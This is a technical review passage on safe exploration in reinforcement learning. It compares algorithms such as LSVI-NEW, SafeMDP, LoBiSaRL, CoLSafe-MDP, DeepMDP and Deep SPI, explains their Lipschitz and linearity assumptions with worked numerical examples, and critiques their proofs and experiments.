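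SLUCB-QVI has no backward construction because Amani and colleagues assume a known safe action in every state. Shi and colleagues compared it with LSVI-NEW on a simulated robot that crosses a 10-by-10 map with rocks and cliffs and may veer from the commanded direction. SLUCB-QVI broke the safety limit in 71% of episodes and LSVI-NEW in none, with similar average rewards of 54.9 and 53.6. In synthetic tasks with three steps per episode, SLUCB-QVI broke the limit in 83% of episodes and LSVI-NEW again in none. SLUCB-QVI was not designed for settings like these, but the comparison shows how often step-by-step checks can fail when some states are unsafe.

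These checks can require a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues allow infinitely many states and actions, so a program cannot check them one by one. Amani and colleagues note that finding the best action in a certified set can be intractable even when the full set of feature vectors is convex. In their experiments, they made the problem manageable by restricting the available vectors to 100 line segments starting at the seed.

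### Why every kept action is safe

The safety theorem of Shi and colleagues states that, with probability 1 − p, LSVI-NEW satisfies the limit at every step of every episode. The proof has a statistical part and an induction over steps.

The statistical part shows that the upper bounds are valid. It uses a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári on least-squares estimates, which holds even when the learner chooses each action based on earlier readings. With probability 1 − p, the true weights stay within a set distance of the estimated ones at all steps of all episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, the error in a transition's estimated cost is then no larger than the transition's confidence width. The upper bound is therefore at least as high as the true cost for every transition, including those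 the learner has never tried.

The induction then goes from the last step to the first:

- At step H, every kept state has an upper bound within the limit, so its true cost is within the limit as well.
- Suppose that from every kept state at step h + 1, the learner can finish the episode safely by choosing only kept actions. Now take any kept action at step h. By the first condition, its cost is within the limit whichever next state occurs. By the second, that next state is a kept one, and the rest of the episode is safe by the supposition.
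- Repeating the argument down to step 1 covers the whole episode.

In both versions of the paper, the right-hand side of the inequality for the true cost uses the true weights instead of the estimated ones. This appears to be a misprint, and the argument works once it is corrected.

The failure probability p applies to the whole run, so the risk does not build up from episode to episode. If a failure occurs, the theorem does not limit the number of violations. Choosing a smaller p increases β only slightly, because β depends on p only through the square root of a logarithm. With T = 100,000, M = 1 and λ = 2, reducing p from 0.05 to 0.0005 increases the noise part of β by about 15%.

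The proof uses neither the Lipschitz condition nor the estimated transition probabilities. The constant δ appears in LSVI-NEW only in the exploration bonuses, which affect how the learner chooses among the kept actions but not which ones it keeps. If the Lipschitz condition fails or the designer enters the wrong value of δ, the learner may earn much less than it could, but it still stays within the limit with probability 1 − p.

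The induction shows that kept actions are safe, but the learner also needs at least one kept action to choose. In the running example, the seed always qualifies because its remainder is 0, so its width is 0 and its upper bound is its known cost. With random transitions, the seed may not qualify, because Shi and colleagues assume a known cost for only one transition at each step of the seed. If a seed action has a second possible next state, that transition may have a wide confidence width, and its upper bound can exceed the limit even though the learner knows the transition is safe. The two conditions, applied literally, could then discard the seed. Exempting the seed from the test would solve this without risk, since its safety is assumed from the start.

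### What the learner must know in advance

LSVI-NEW needs a seed safe subgraph, the set of possible next states for every state-action pair, a feature map in which the safety cost is linear, and the bounds that β depends on.

The seed makes the first episode safe, but a designer may know that a behaviour is safe without knowing its exact cost. Amani and colleagues show that their algorithm can handle this by first playing the safe action repeatedly. The number of plays it needs is between 16 log(K) and 64 log(K), divided by the square of the safety margin. With 10,000 episodes and the example's margin of 0.6, this is roughly 410 to 1,640 plays.

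The second condition requires the sets of possible next states. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret without them, and they also consider errors in the sets. If an action's set wrongly includes an unsafe state, the learner never takes that action, and it loses reward in every episode if the action is optimal. If the set omits an unsafe state that the action can lead to, the learner will eventually enter that state. When in doubt, listing too many next states is therefore safer than listing too few, because an extra one can only reduce reward.

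The learner cannot safely fill in these sets of possible next states from experience. If an action never leads to a particular state in 1,000 trials, that state could still have a probability of about 0.003. The requirement also excludes some common models of noise. If a robot's position has a normally distributed error, every position on the map has a non-zero probability, including those at the bottom of a cliff, so no action passes. The designer has to assume a maximum error instead.

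The feature map has to describe whole transitions, including the next state. Shi and colleagues use a linear mixture model, in which the transition probabilities are also weighted sums of these features. They reject the more common linear model, where the features describe only the state and the action, because they say it allows any state to be reached from any other, so that no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. That claim is too strong. If each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the common model fits every task with finitely many states and actions, including tasks in which some states are unreachable. The mixture model still has an advantage here, because it lets the safety cost depend on where an action leads.

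### Why intermediate actions must be available

Linearity lets the learner predict the cost of distant actions, but the learner needs nearby actions to collect data and approach the limit gradually. Star convexity ensures that nearby actions exist, because if a vector φ is available, so is every mixture αφ + (1 − α)φ⁰ of φ and the seed vector φ⁰. In the example, if the machine can run at x = 1, it can also run at every speed between 0 and 1.

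For actions with several possible next states, Shi and colleagues mix each next state's vector with the seed vector, using a separate weight for each state. Their published formula also requires these weights to add up to 1. With a single next state, the weight would have to be 1, leaving no intermediate points. In their proof, they mix the vectors without this requirement, which is probably what they meant.

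Suppose only x = 0 and x = 1 are available. The learner can certify x = 1 only if 0.2 plus the highest plausible slope is at most 0.8. Even if it correctly estimates the slope at 0.6, certification fails as long as the range of plausible slopes has any width. That range doesn't shrink, because the learner can only take readings at x = 0. The learner therefore stays at x = 0 and loses 0.6 at every step. It would also be stuck if the true slope were 0.3 and x = 1 were well within the limit, unless it knew from the start that the slope could not exceed 0.6.

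Amani and colleagues justify the assumption with a similar case. The seed action has features (1, 0), the other action has features (0, 1) and earns more, and there are no actions in between, so the learner never switches. Their example sets the limit at 2, but they assume that costs never exceed 1, which makes every action safe by definition. The example works with a limit of 0.8 and a true cost of 0.5 for the better action.

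In their preprint, Shi and colleagues cite this case as evidence that safe algorithms with sublinear regret require star convexity. It shows only that some gaps prevent sublinear regret. Suppose the machine has five speeds, x = 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the slope is known to be at most 3. The learner can try 0.1 almost immediately and use the readings to narrow the width. With a correct estimate of 0.6, it certifies 0.5 once the width is down to 0.6, and 0.9 once it is below about 0.067. It never certifies x = 1, because that speed lies exactly at the limit. The learner then loses 0.06 per step indefinitely, so its regret is still linear, but a tenth of what it would be at the seed. If the best safe speed were 0.9 instead, the gaps would only delay the learner.

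Such gaps occur in practice. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, describe a car at an intersection that can either slow down to let another car pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it. A collision-avoidance system blocks the speeds in between, so no line of available actions connects the slow choices to the fast ones. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove sublinear regret under an assumption that restricts the available vectors only near the seed and near the cost limit. Amani and colleagues do not need star convexity for randomised policies whose expected cost must stay within the limit.

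## Certifying untried states from their distance to known ones

LSVI-NEW can certify distant actions because it assumes that the safety cost is a weighted sum of known features. A designer who cannot find such features can make the weaker assumption that safety changes only gradually from one state to the next. Several methods assume that the safety function itself is Lipschitz with a known constant L. Shi and colleagues use their Lipschitz condition only to limit the reward the learner loses. When the constant is also used to decide which states the learner may enter, a wrong value can cause an accident.

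### The distance rule

These methods usually measure safety instead of cost, so the value has to stay at or above a threshold. Suppose the learner measures a safety value of 1.0 at some state, the threshold is 0.4 and L = 2. At distance d from that state, the value is at least 1.0 − 2d, which stays at or above 0.4 as long as d is at most 0.3. Every state within 0.3 is therefore safe, even if the learner has never visited it. In general,

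certified distance = (lower bound on the value − threshold) / L.

If the measurement may be off by 0.2, the lower bound is 0.8 and the certified distance shrinks to 0.2.

The learner can then move towards the edge of this range, measure again and certify more. Its progress depends on how the true slope compares with L. Suppose measurements are exact and safety falls by only 0.5 per unit of distance in some direction, so that it reaches the threshold at distance 1.2. At distance 0.3 the learner measures 0.85 and certifies another 0.225. Each move covers a quarter of the remaining distance, because the true slope is a quarter of L. After eight moves about 10% of the distance remains, and the learner never reaches the boundary.

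An L that is too large only slows the learner down, but one that is too small can make it certify unsafe states. With L = 1 in the first calculation, the learner would certify every state within a distance of 0.6, but a function that falls at a rate of 2 drops below the threshold after 0.3.

The speed example, with its cost of 0.2 + 0.6x and limit of 0.8, shows what the learner loses without linearity. If the learner knows the slope is at most 3, the linear method and the distance rule both certify speeds up to 0.2 from x = 0. After accurate readings at 0.2, the linear method can certify x = 1, while the distance rule certifies only another 0.16 and reaches about 0.89 after ten moves. Gaps between the available speeds can also stop the distance rule. If the machine has only the speeds 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the rule certifies speeds only up to 0.28 from a reading at 0.1, so a learner using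 it never reaches 0.5, though one using the linear method could.

In return, the rule is safe for curved costs. The linear learner certified unsafe speeds when the true cost was 0.2 + 0.8x². The distance rule with L = 3 cannot certify an unsafe speed in this case, because the slope of that cost never exceeds 1.6 between 0 and 1.

### SafeMDP and the way back

Turchetta and colleagues built the SafeMDP algorithm on the distance rule. It is for tasks with finitely many states, where the result of every action is known in advance but the set of safe states is not. Its goal is to find as much of the safe region as possible, and it does not use reward.

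SafeMDP models the safety function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, which specifies how strongly the values at two states are correlated. From a set of noisy readings, the process then produces an estimate and a standard deviation for every state, including unvisited ones. SafeMDP repeats five steps:

1. It computes an interval for each state, the estimate plus or minus √β standard deviations, and intersects it with the earlier intervals for that state. The bounds can therefore only tighten.
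2. It takes the lower bound at each state in the current safe set, subtracts L times the distance to other states, and accepts every state where the result is still at or above the threshold.
3. From the accepted states, it keeps those that the learner can enter in one step from the current safe set and from which it can get back to that set through accepted states. The way back may take any number of steps.
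4. It looks for expanders, which are safe states where a reading as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new state.
5. It sends the learner to the expander with the widest interval, along the shortest safe path, and takes a reading there. It stops when every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

The return requirement serves the same purpose as LSVI-NEW's backward construction in tasks without restarts, where a learner that entered a safe state with no safe exit would be stuck there permanently.

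Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − p, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finishes exploring after a finite number of readings. By then it has certified every state that the distance rule could reach with knowledge accurate to ε. Their bound on the number of readings grows with the number of safely reachable states and with 1/ε². Exploration is complete only relative to L and the seed, so the guarantee doesn't cover safe states beyond a gap that the rule cannot cross.

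The proof needs extremely wide intervals. Its formula for β contains the term 300γ · log³(t/p), where t is the number of readings and γ measures how much t readings can reveal about the safety function. With t = 100 and p = 0.05, even γ = 1 gives an interval of more than 360 standard deviations on each side. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. A normally distributed value falls below the lower end of that interval about 8% of the time. They chose this setting to guarantee safety at each iteration separately, not over the whole run.

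Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The rover could move in four directions and would fail on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. The area contained a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

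SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Each of the four baselines left something out:

- Without the search for expanders, exploration was safe but covered only a small part of the area.
- Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety constraint, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually tried an unsafe action.
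- With random moves, it also tried an unsafe action.

The comparison is good evidence that the learner needs both the safety check and the return check. It is weaker evidence for the distance rule, because Turchetta and colleagues did not use the rule to certify states in this test. They accepted a transition if its Gaussian process interval was above the threshold, and used the Lipschitz constant L only to pick expanders. They relied on a kernel they had tuned for this terrain to generalise to unvisited places.

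### Lipschitz transitions

In SafeMDP, the learner knows where its actions lead. When a learner doesn't know this, the designer can apply the Lipschitz assumption to the transitions. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) does this for systems that should settle at a target state, such as a pendulum balancing upright. The method starts with an approximate model and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors.

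Their safety test uses a Lyapunov function, which is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. Take all states where this function is below some level. If the policy lowers it at every step from each of those states, the system stays among them and eventually reaches the target. A program cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. The function must drop at each grid point by more than

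(L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v) · τ,

where the three constants belong to the Lyapunov function, the system and the policy, and τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. If all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.01, the required drop is 0.03. A finer grid lowers this requirement but takes longer to check.

In a simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and the pendulum had never fallen. The new policy also performed much better than the policy computed from the faulty model, the only policy it was compared with. As in the Mars test, the Gaussian process intervals decided which untried actions were safe, again with β fixed at 2. The Lipschitz constants still covered the gaps between grid points.

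Two years later, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, removed the Gaussian process altogether. They assume that the same action always has the same result in the same state, that the learner observes results without noise, and that

distance between results ≤ L_s · distance between states + L_a · distance between actions.

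For deterministic tasks, this is close to the transition inequality of the usual Lipschitz Markov decision process, with separate constants for states and actions.

Every observed transition then limits the possible results of untried ones. Suppose states are points on a line, L_s = 2, and an action took the learner from 1.0 to 0.4. State 1.2 is 0.2 away from 1.0, so the same action from there must end within 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of the observed result, between 0 and 0.8. If all points from 0 to 1 are safe, 1.2 is safe too, because the action is certain to return the learner to a safe point. From 1.4 the result could be anywhere between −0.4 and 1.2, so the learner cannot certify that state yet. Each further observation of the action gives another range, and the result must lie in all of them.

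Bıyık and colleagues use no separate safety function and call a state safe if the learner is certain to be able to return from it to the seed set. Starting with the seed set, their algorithm adds every state that has an action whose possible results are all in the set, and repeats this until it finds no more. The learner may take an action only if all its possible results are in the set. If the constants are correct, the learner stays in the set with probability 1.

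To decide what to try next, the algorithm estimates how much each safe action would narrow the possible results of all state-action pairs, and divides this by the number of steps needed to try it. In two simulated tasks where the state is a single number, Bıyık and colleagues compared this strategy with random actions, random safe actions, and a greedy search for the largest immediate growth of the safe set.

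In Muddy Jumper, a robot jumps along a line and gets stuck if it goes too far into the mud on either side. Random exploration ended in an unsafe state after a few actions, while the methods limited to certified actions stayed safe. The new strategy enlarged the safe set faster than the baselines. The greedy search did well at first but later fell behind even random safe actions.

In Hilly Jumper, a slope is dangerous if it is too steep for the robot to return from. The new strategy again enlarged the safe set fastest, although no method found the whole safe region, from −6.6 to 6.6, within 600 actions. The greedy search reached −6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other, and stayed near its first limit even when Bıyık and colleagues extended the run to 2,000 actions. The task compares how quickly the methods explore but is a weak test of their safety, because even random exploration never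 crashed: its jumps were short, and the slopes near the centre pushed the robot back.

Removing the Gaussian process increased the computation required. Muddy Jumper begins with 101 sampled states and 121 actions, so the algorithm must track the possible results of 12,221 state-action pairs. If each state were described by two numbers, sampled at the same spacing, there would be 10,201 states and more than 1.2 million pairs. The boundary of the safe set also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the learner has to explore all of it because each observation is only informative about nearby points.

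### LoBiSaRL and limits on movement

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) allows transitions to be both unknown and random. Its algorithm, LoBiSaRL, also needs less information about safety. After each action, it receives feedback only on whether the action was safe, not how safe it was.

Wachi and colleagues assume that each state-action pair has a safety score, a weighted sum of its features, and that a known increasing function converts this score into a probability of being safe. As in LSVI-NEW, the learner estimates the weights from data. Predicting safety several steps ahead takes two further assumptions. The first is a Lipschitz feature map, so that similar states and actions have similar feature vectors. The second is a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, under which the state moves at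 most a distance d̄ per step. If the learner takes an action at distance x from the conservative one, the state moves at most d̄ + ηx, where η is a known constant. This bound holds for every possible next state, not just on average.

Together, these assumptions limit how quickly the safety score can fall. Let L_φ be the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, L_c that of the conservative policy, m the number of features, and x and x′ the distances from the conservative action at two consecutive steps. The score then changes by at most

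√m · L_φ · [(1 + L_c)(d̄ + ηx) + x + x′]

from one step to the next. The factor √m appears because Wachi and colleagues assume that the weight vector is no longer than this.

With √m · L_φ = 0.1, L_c = 1, η = 1 and d̄ = 0.1, the score can fall by 0.02 per step, or 1.0 over 50 steps, if the learner follows the conservative policy exactly. If its actions stay 0.1 away from the conservative ones throughout, the score can fall by 0.06 per step, or 3.0 in all. LoBiSaRL accepts an action only if the score would stay high enough to the end of the episode, assuming that the learner follows the conservative policy from the next step on. A learner with a larger margin can therefore deviate further from the conservative policy.

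LoBiSaRL uses the higher of two lower bounds on the current score. One comes from the estimated weights and improves with data. The other starts from the score of the conservative policy in the initial state and subtracts the most the score could have fallen since then. This bound needs no data, so it is most useful early in training.

The guarantee is harder to meet over long episodes because the probabilities of being safe at each step multiply. (The printed theorem multiplies the probabilities of being unsafe instead, apparently by mistake.) To be safe for 50 steps with probability 0.99, the learner needs a probability of about 0.9998 at each step. With the logistic function that Wachi and colleagues suggest for yes-or-no feedback, this requires a score of about 8.5. Their assumptions cap the score at √m, where m is the number of features, so no policy can reach that score with fewer than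 73 features.

Wachi and colleagues' LoBiSaRL is closest to the transition half of Shi and colleagues' condition, since both limit how far features can move as the episode continues. But Shi and colleagues limit how far apart the consequences of two different choices can be, while LoBiSaRL limits how far each step can move along a single path. It therefore does not keep similar choices close together in the same way. Two states 0.01 apart may each move by d̄ = 0.1 in opposite directions, even under the conservative policy, and end up 0.21 apart. With δ = 1, Shi and colleagues' condition would forbid this unless the distance between the optimal pair and the seed pair also grew 21-fold. In LoBiSaRL, a wrong limit on movement can make the learner unsafe, not just reduce its reward.

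Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated environments, each a 20-by-20 grid with episodes of 50 steps. The learner moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. The table shows rewards relative to the reward of the agent that ignored safety.

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Reward only, safety ignored | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model, based on Amani and colleagues | 0.73 | 18.3 |
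| Safety check for the current step only | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both methods use the same kind of safety model. Looking ahead removed the remaining 3.3 unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about 12%. The linear baseline was at a disadvantage because Wachi and colleagues generated the safety function to fit their own model.

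### Replacing the Gaussian process

The computing time of SafeMDP's Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take about eight times as long. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings. The designer chooses a bandwidth λ, and readings further away than λ get no weight.

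Every reading in such an average comes from within λ, where the true value differs by at most Lλ under the Lipschitz assumption, so the average is off by at most Lλ plus an allowance for noise. For example, if L = 2 and λ = 0.05, Lλ is 0.1. If the average is 1.0 and the noise is negligible, the lower bound is then 0.9, and the distance rule with a threshold of 0.4 certifies everything within 0.25. More readings reduce the noise allowance but not Lλ. Choosing a smaller λ lowers Lλ, though fewer readings then count towards each average.

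Baumann and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe, tunes the parameters of a controller, and each reading comes from a complete run with one setting. They compared it with SafeOpt, an earlier Gaussian-process algorithm, on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the algorithms tuned two parameters over 410 runs. Both found better settings than the initial one. SafeOpt took more than an hour to choose its last setting on a standard laptop, while CoLSafe took 12.5 seconds. However, SafeOpt certified a larger safe region. In this test, L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, which makes the permanent part of CoLSafe's error bound 0.875, so it has to reject any setting whose estimated safety value is closer than that to the threshold. Baumann and colleagues recommend SafeOpt when computing time is not a concern and there are few readings. They don't report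 the number of violations for either algorithm.

A follow-up, *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), adds a guarantee on the final controller's quality. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) extends the approach to tasks in which the learner moves from state to state. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, uses SafeMDP's distance, reachability and return checks, and again assumes that the outcome of each action is known. It explores until its estimates of the safety values are accurate enough, then looks for reward within the certified region. The same constant L applies to the safety and reward functions, both initially unknown.

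With finitely many states, the estimator takes very little compute. CoLSafe-MDP stores three running sums for each state and uses them to compute the average and its error bound. A new reading changes these sums only for states within λ, so the update time doesn't grow with the number of readings.

Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP against SNO-MDP, a 2020 algorithm by Wachi and Sui that uses Gaussian processes. On a synthetic 20-by-20 grid, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and both found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to expand the safe set but finished sooner. The second test used Martian terrain on a 40-by-40 grid, with randomly generated rewards and a slope limit of 29 degrees.

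| Result on Martian terrain | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

CoLSafe-MDP was nearly 14 times as fast as SNO-MDP during exploration and 2.4 times as fast overall. The claim that it certifies nearly three times as many states is uncertain, because the reported count of 1,979 cannot be the number of safe cells on a 40-by-40 grid. Such a grid has 1,600 cells, and Murali and colleagues describe one-sixth of them as unsafe, which leaves about 1,333. They also ran SNO-MDP with a rule that stops expanding the safe set early if the best policy already heads for its interior, which may account for part of the difference.

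The theorem about reward guarantees that the learned policy's value is within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, and more data cannot reduce this bound to zero. Here b is a chosen accuracy that must be greater than Lλ, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. With the experiments' values of L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is more than 16, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. The learned policies may do much better than that, but with a fixed bandwidth the theorem does not guarantee sublinear regret.

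### When the experimenter supplies the constant

All these experiments are simulations, where the experimenter can often calculate L from the program. Bıyık and colleagues did this for Muddy Jumper, where the formula for the robot's movement gives exactly L_s = 3. For Hilly Jumper they used 1.4. No constant holds everywhere there, because the slopes get steeper without end, but on the range they sampled the true value is at most about 1.32. The assumption therefore held in both tasks, so the theorem rules out violations by a correct program. The runs were still useful for measuring how quickly the safe set grew and how much of it the learner found.

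For the Mars test of CoLSafe-MDP, Murali and colleagues instead reused L = 0.08 from their synthetic grid. The safety value is minus the tangent of the slope, which is about −0.55 at 29 degrees. If neighbouring cells are 1 apart, L = 0.08 means that level ground must be at least seven cells from a 29-degree slope. Murali and colleagues do not report checking this on the terrain, which includes a crater. The algorithm avoided violations on this map, but that does not confirm the Lipschitz assumption behind the guarantee.

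Even 100 runs without a violation, as in the LoBiSaRL experiment, are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 3%. A more revealing experiment would give the algorithm half or a quarter of the true Lipschitz constant L and count the violations. That would show how large an error in L the learner can tolerate. This matters on a real machine, where the designer has no formula for L and has to estimate it from data or physical limits.

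## Choosing features and measuring the constants

A Lipschitz constant depends on the designer's features as well as on the machine. With poor features, a task may have no finite constant. Even with good features, the constant is hard to measure, because a safe learner collects data only among pairs it has already certified as safe.

### What the features must separate

Suppose the machine in the running example gets a reward of 0.5 at x = 0.5 when it is cold and 0.3 when it is hot. The feature vector (1, x) leaves out temperature, so it is (1, 0.5) in both cases. The rewards differ by 0.2 at distance 0, and no finite L satisfies 0.2 ≤ L · 0. The same problem arises if the rewards are equal but what happens next differs, for example because the hot machine is about to stall. Adding temperature as a feature helps only if its scale is large enough. If the hot and cold machines are only 0.001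 apart in the new feature, L must be at least 200.

Besides separating pairs, a useful map has to place them close together when their rewards and futures are similar. If a map gives each pair its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then any two pairs are √2 apart. Rewards between 0 and 1 then have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.71, however erratic they are. But no pair has a close neighbour, so the learner cannot use what it knows about one pair to judge another.

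If the reward is linear in the features, with weight vector θ, the rewards of two pairs u and v differ by θ · (φ(u) − φ(v)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most the length of θ times the distance between the feature vectors, with equality when the vectors differ in the direction of θ. The raw constant is therefore the length of θ, provided that pairs can differ in that direction. In the running example, θ = (0.2, 0.6) has length 0.63, but the first feature is always 1, so only the second weight matters and the constant is 0.6, as before.

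Multiplying all features by 10 divides the weights by 10, which also divides the raw constant by 10, but normalised distances and δ stay the same. A small raw constant is therefore evidence of a smooth task only if the designer also states the scale of the features.

Rescaling a single feature does change normalised distances. Suppose the seed and the optimum differ only in speed, by 1, and a temperature difference of 0.1 changes the reward by 0.16, or 20% of the optimal reward. Two pairs that differ only by this temperature difference have a normalised distance of 0.1, so δ would have to be at least 2. If the designer multiplies the temperature feature by 10, their normalised distance becomes 1 and δ = 0.2 is enough for them. But if differences in speed lead to differences in temperature later, the rescaling also increases those later distances, which can break the transition inequality.

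### Distances built from rewards and transitions

Instead of choosing features and then checking the condition, one can define distance by the rewards and transitions themselves. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, start from an equivalence called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. This is very strict, since probabilities of 0.5 and 0.501 already make two states different. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace it with a bisimulation metric, a distance that satisfies

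d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to at most 1. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, with d as the distance between individual states. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the computation starts with all distances at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most c_T^n. With a discount factor γ, the usual weights are c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses.

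Suppose γ = 0.9, and two states s and t both have a reward of 0. Their only action leads either to a good state or to a bad one, where the reward at every step from then on is 1 or 0 respectively. The probability of reaching the good state is 0.5 from s and 0.6 from t. The distance D between the good and the bad state satisfies D = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × D, so D = 1. Turning one distribution of next states into the other requires moving a probability of 0.1 over this distance, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Under strict bisimulation, s and t would only be classed as different, with no measure of how much they differ.

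Both terms in the formula are non-negative, so neither can exceed d(s, t). The rewards of two states therefore differ by at most d/c_R, and their next-state distributions by at most d/c_T. In every finite task with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 gives constants of 10 for rewards and about 1.11 for transitions. A sudden jump in reward stays within these limits because it increases the distance d between the states on either side.

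Ferns and colleagues also prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most d/c_R when c_T is at least γ. In the example, the values of s and t are 4.5 and 5.4, and their difference of 0.9 equals the bound, 0.09/0.1. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a version without the weight on rewards, in which the optimal value has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) shows that the metric also exists for infinitely many states.

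A safe learner cannot compute this distance at the start, because the formula needs the rewards and transition probabilities of every action, including unsafe ones. Two states can be far apart even if they differ only in what an unsafe action would do. The formula also ignores the safety cost. If two states have the same rewards and futures but different safety costs, their distance is 0, so any safety cost computed from features built on this distance would be the same for both. A designer would have to add a third term to the formula for the difference in safety cost.

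The metric is also slow to compute. The running time grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes the computation take more than 16 times as long. Ferns and colleagues illustrated the metric on a 5-by-5 grid and noted that computing all pairwise distances was impractical. They also tried a simpler metric based on total variation, which compares probabilities without regard to how similar the next states are. This metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but it was of little use for grouping states at high values of γ. As they raised the allowed distance within a group, it switched abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them.

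### Learning features by prediction

Neural networks can learn features that approximately have these properties. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains an encoder that turns each state, such as a screen image, into a short feature vector. Two other functions use this vector and the action to predict the reward and the distribution of the next feature vector. Training reduces the error in the predicted reward (the reward loss) and the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next feature vector (the transition loss).

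The theory assumes that the predicted reward has a Lipschitz constant K_R and the predicted transitions a constant K_P below 1/γ. The value of the best policy in the learned model then has the constant

K_V = K_R / (1 − γ · K_P).

With γ = 0.99 and both constants equal to 1, K_V is 100. Raising K_P to 1.005 increases K_V to about 198, and the formula no longer applies when K_P is above 1.0101. Gelada and colleagues point out that this limit on K_P is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

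They prove that for two states s₁ and s₂ and any action, the values under a policy with constant K_V differ by at most

K_V · (distance between their feature vectors) + 2 · (reward loss + γ · K_V · transition loss) / (1 − γ).

If both losses are 0, states with different values cannot share a feature vector. Small losses give a much weaker guarantee. With the constants above and both losses at 0.001, the second term is 20. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, so two states with the same features could still differ in value by a fifth of the full range.

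The losses in this theorem are worst cases over all states and actions, which nobody can measure in a large task. Gelada and colleagues therefore also study local losses, averaged over the states and actions that a policy visits. These averages are practical to minimise, but they hide large errors in rarely visited states and actions.

The designer imposes the Lipschitz constants on the learned functions, for example by penalising steep gradients, so the constants do not measure how smooth the environment is. If the real reward jumps, a smooth model cannot fit the jump, but this raises the reward loss only if the data include it. A guaranteed constant of 1 for the network therefore does not rule out a sharp drop in the real reward in a region the learner has never approached.

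### Deep SPI and its local guarantee

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends this approach to a policy that changes during training. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that an update does not noticeably reduce the return, the total discounted reward. It does not mean that the policy satisfies a safety constraint at every step.

A model trained on local losses can mislead the learner, because errors in a region that the current policy almost never enters barely affect the average loss. In one example, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where all true rewards are negative, so a policy optimised in the model heads for that region.

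Their remedy is to limit each policy update. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is slightly above 1. Let D be the largest such ratio, and measure both losses under the old policy. If D and K_P are below 1/γ, the new policy's returns in the model and in the real environment differ by at most

average episode length × (reward loss / γ + K_V · transition loss) / (1/D − γ).

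If the model predicts an improvement larger than a related error bound, the real return improves too.

For γ = 0.99, the largest allowed ratio is about 1.01, so an update can raise an action's probability by at most 1%, for example from 0.50 to 0.505. Even then, the numerical guarantee is weak. With D = 1.005, both losses at 0.001, K_V = 100 and episodes of 100 steps, the bound on the difference between the two returns is about 2,000, although rewards between 0 and 1 cannot produce a return above 100.

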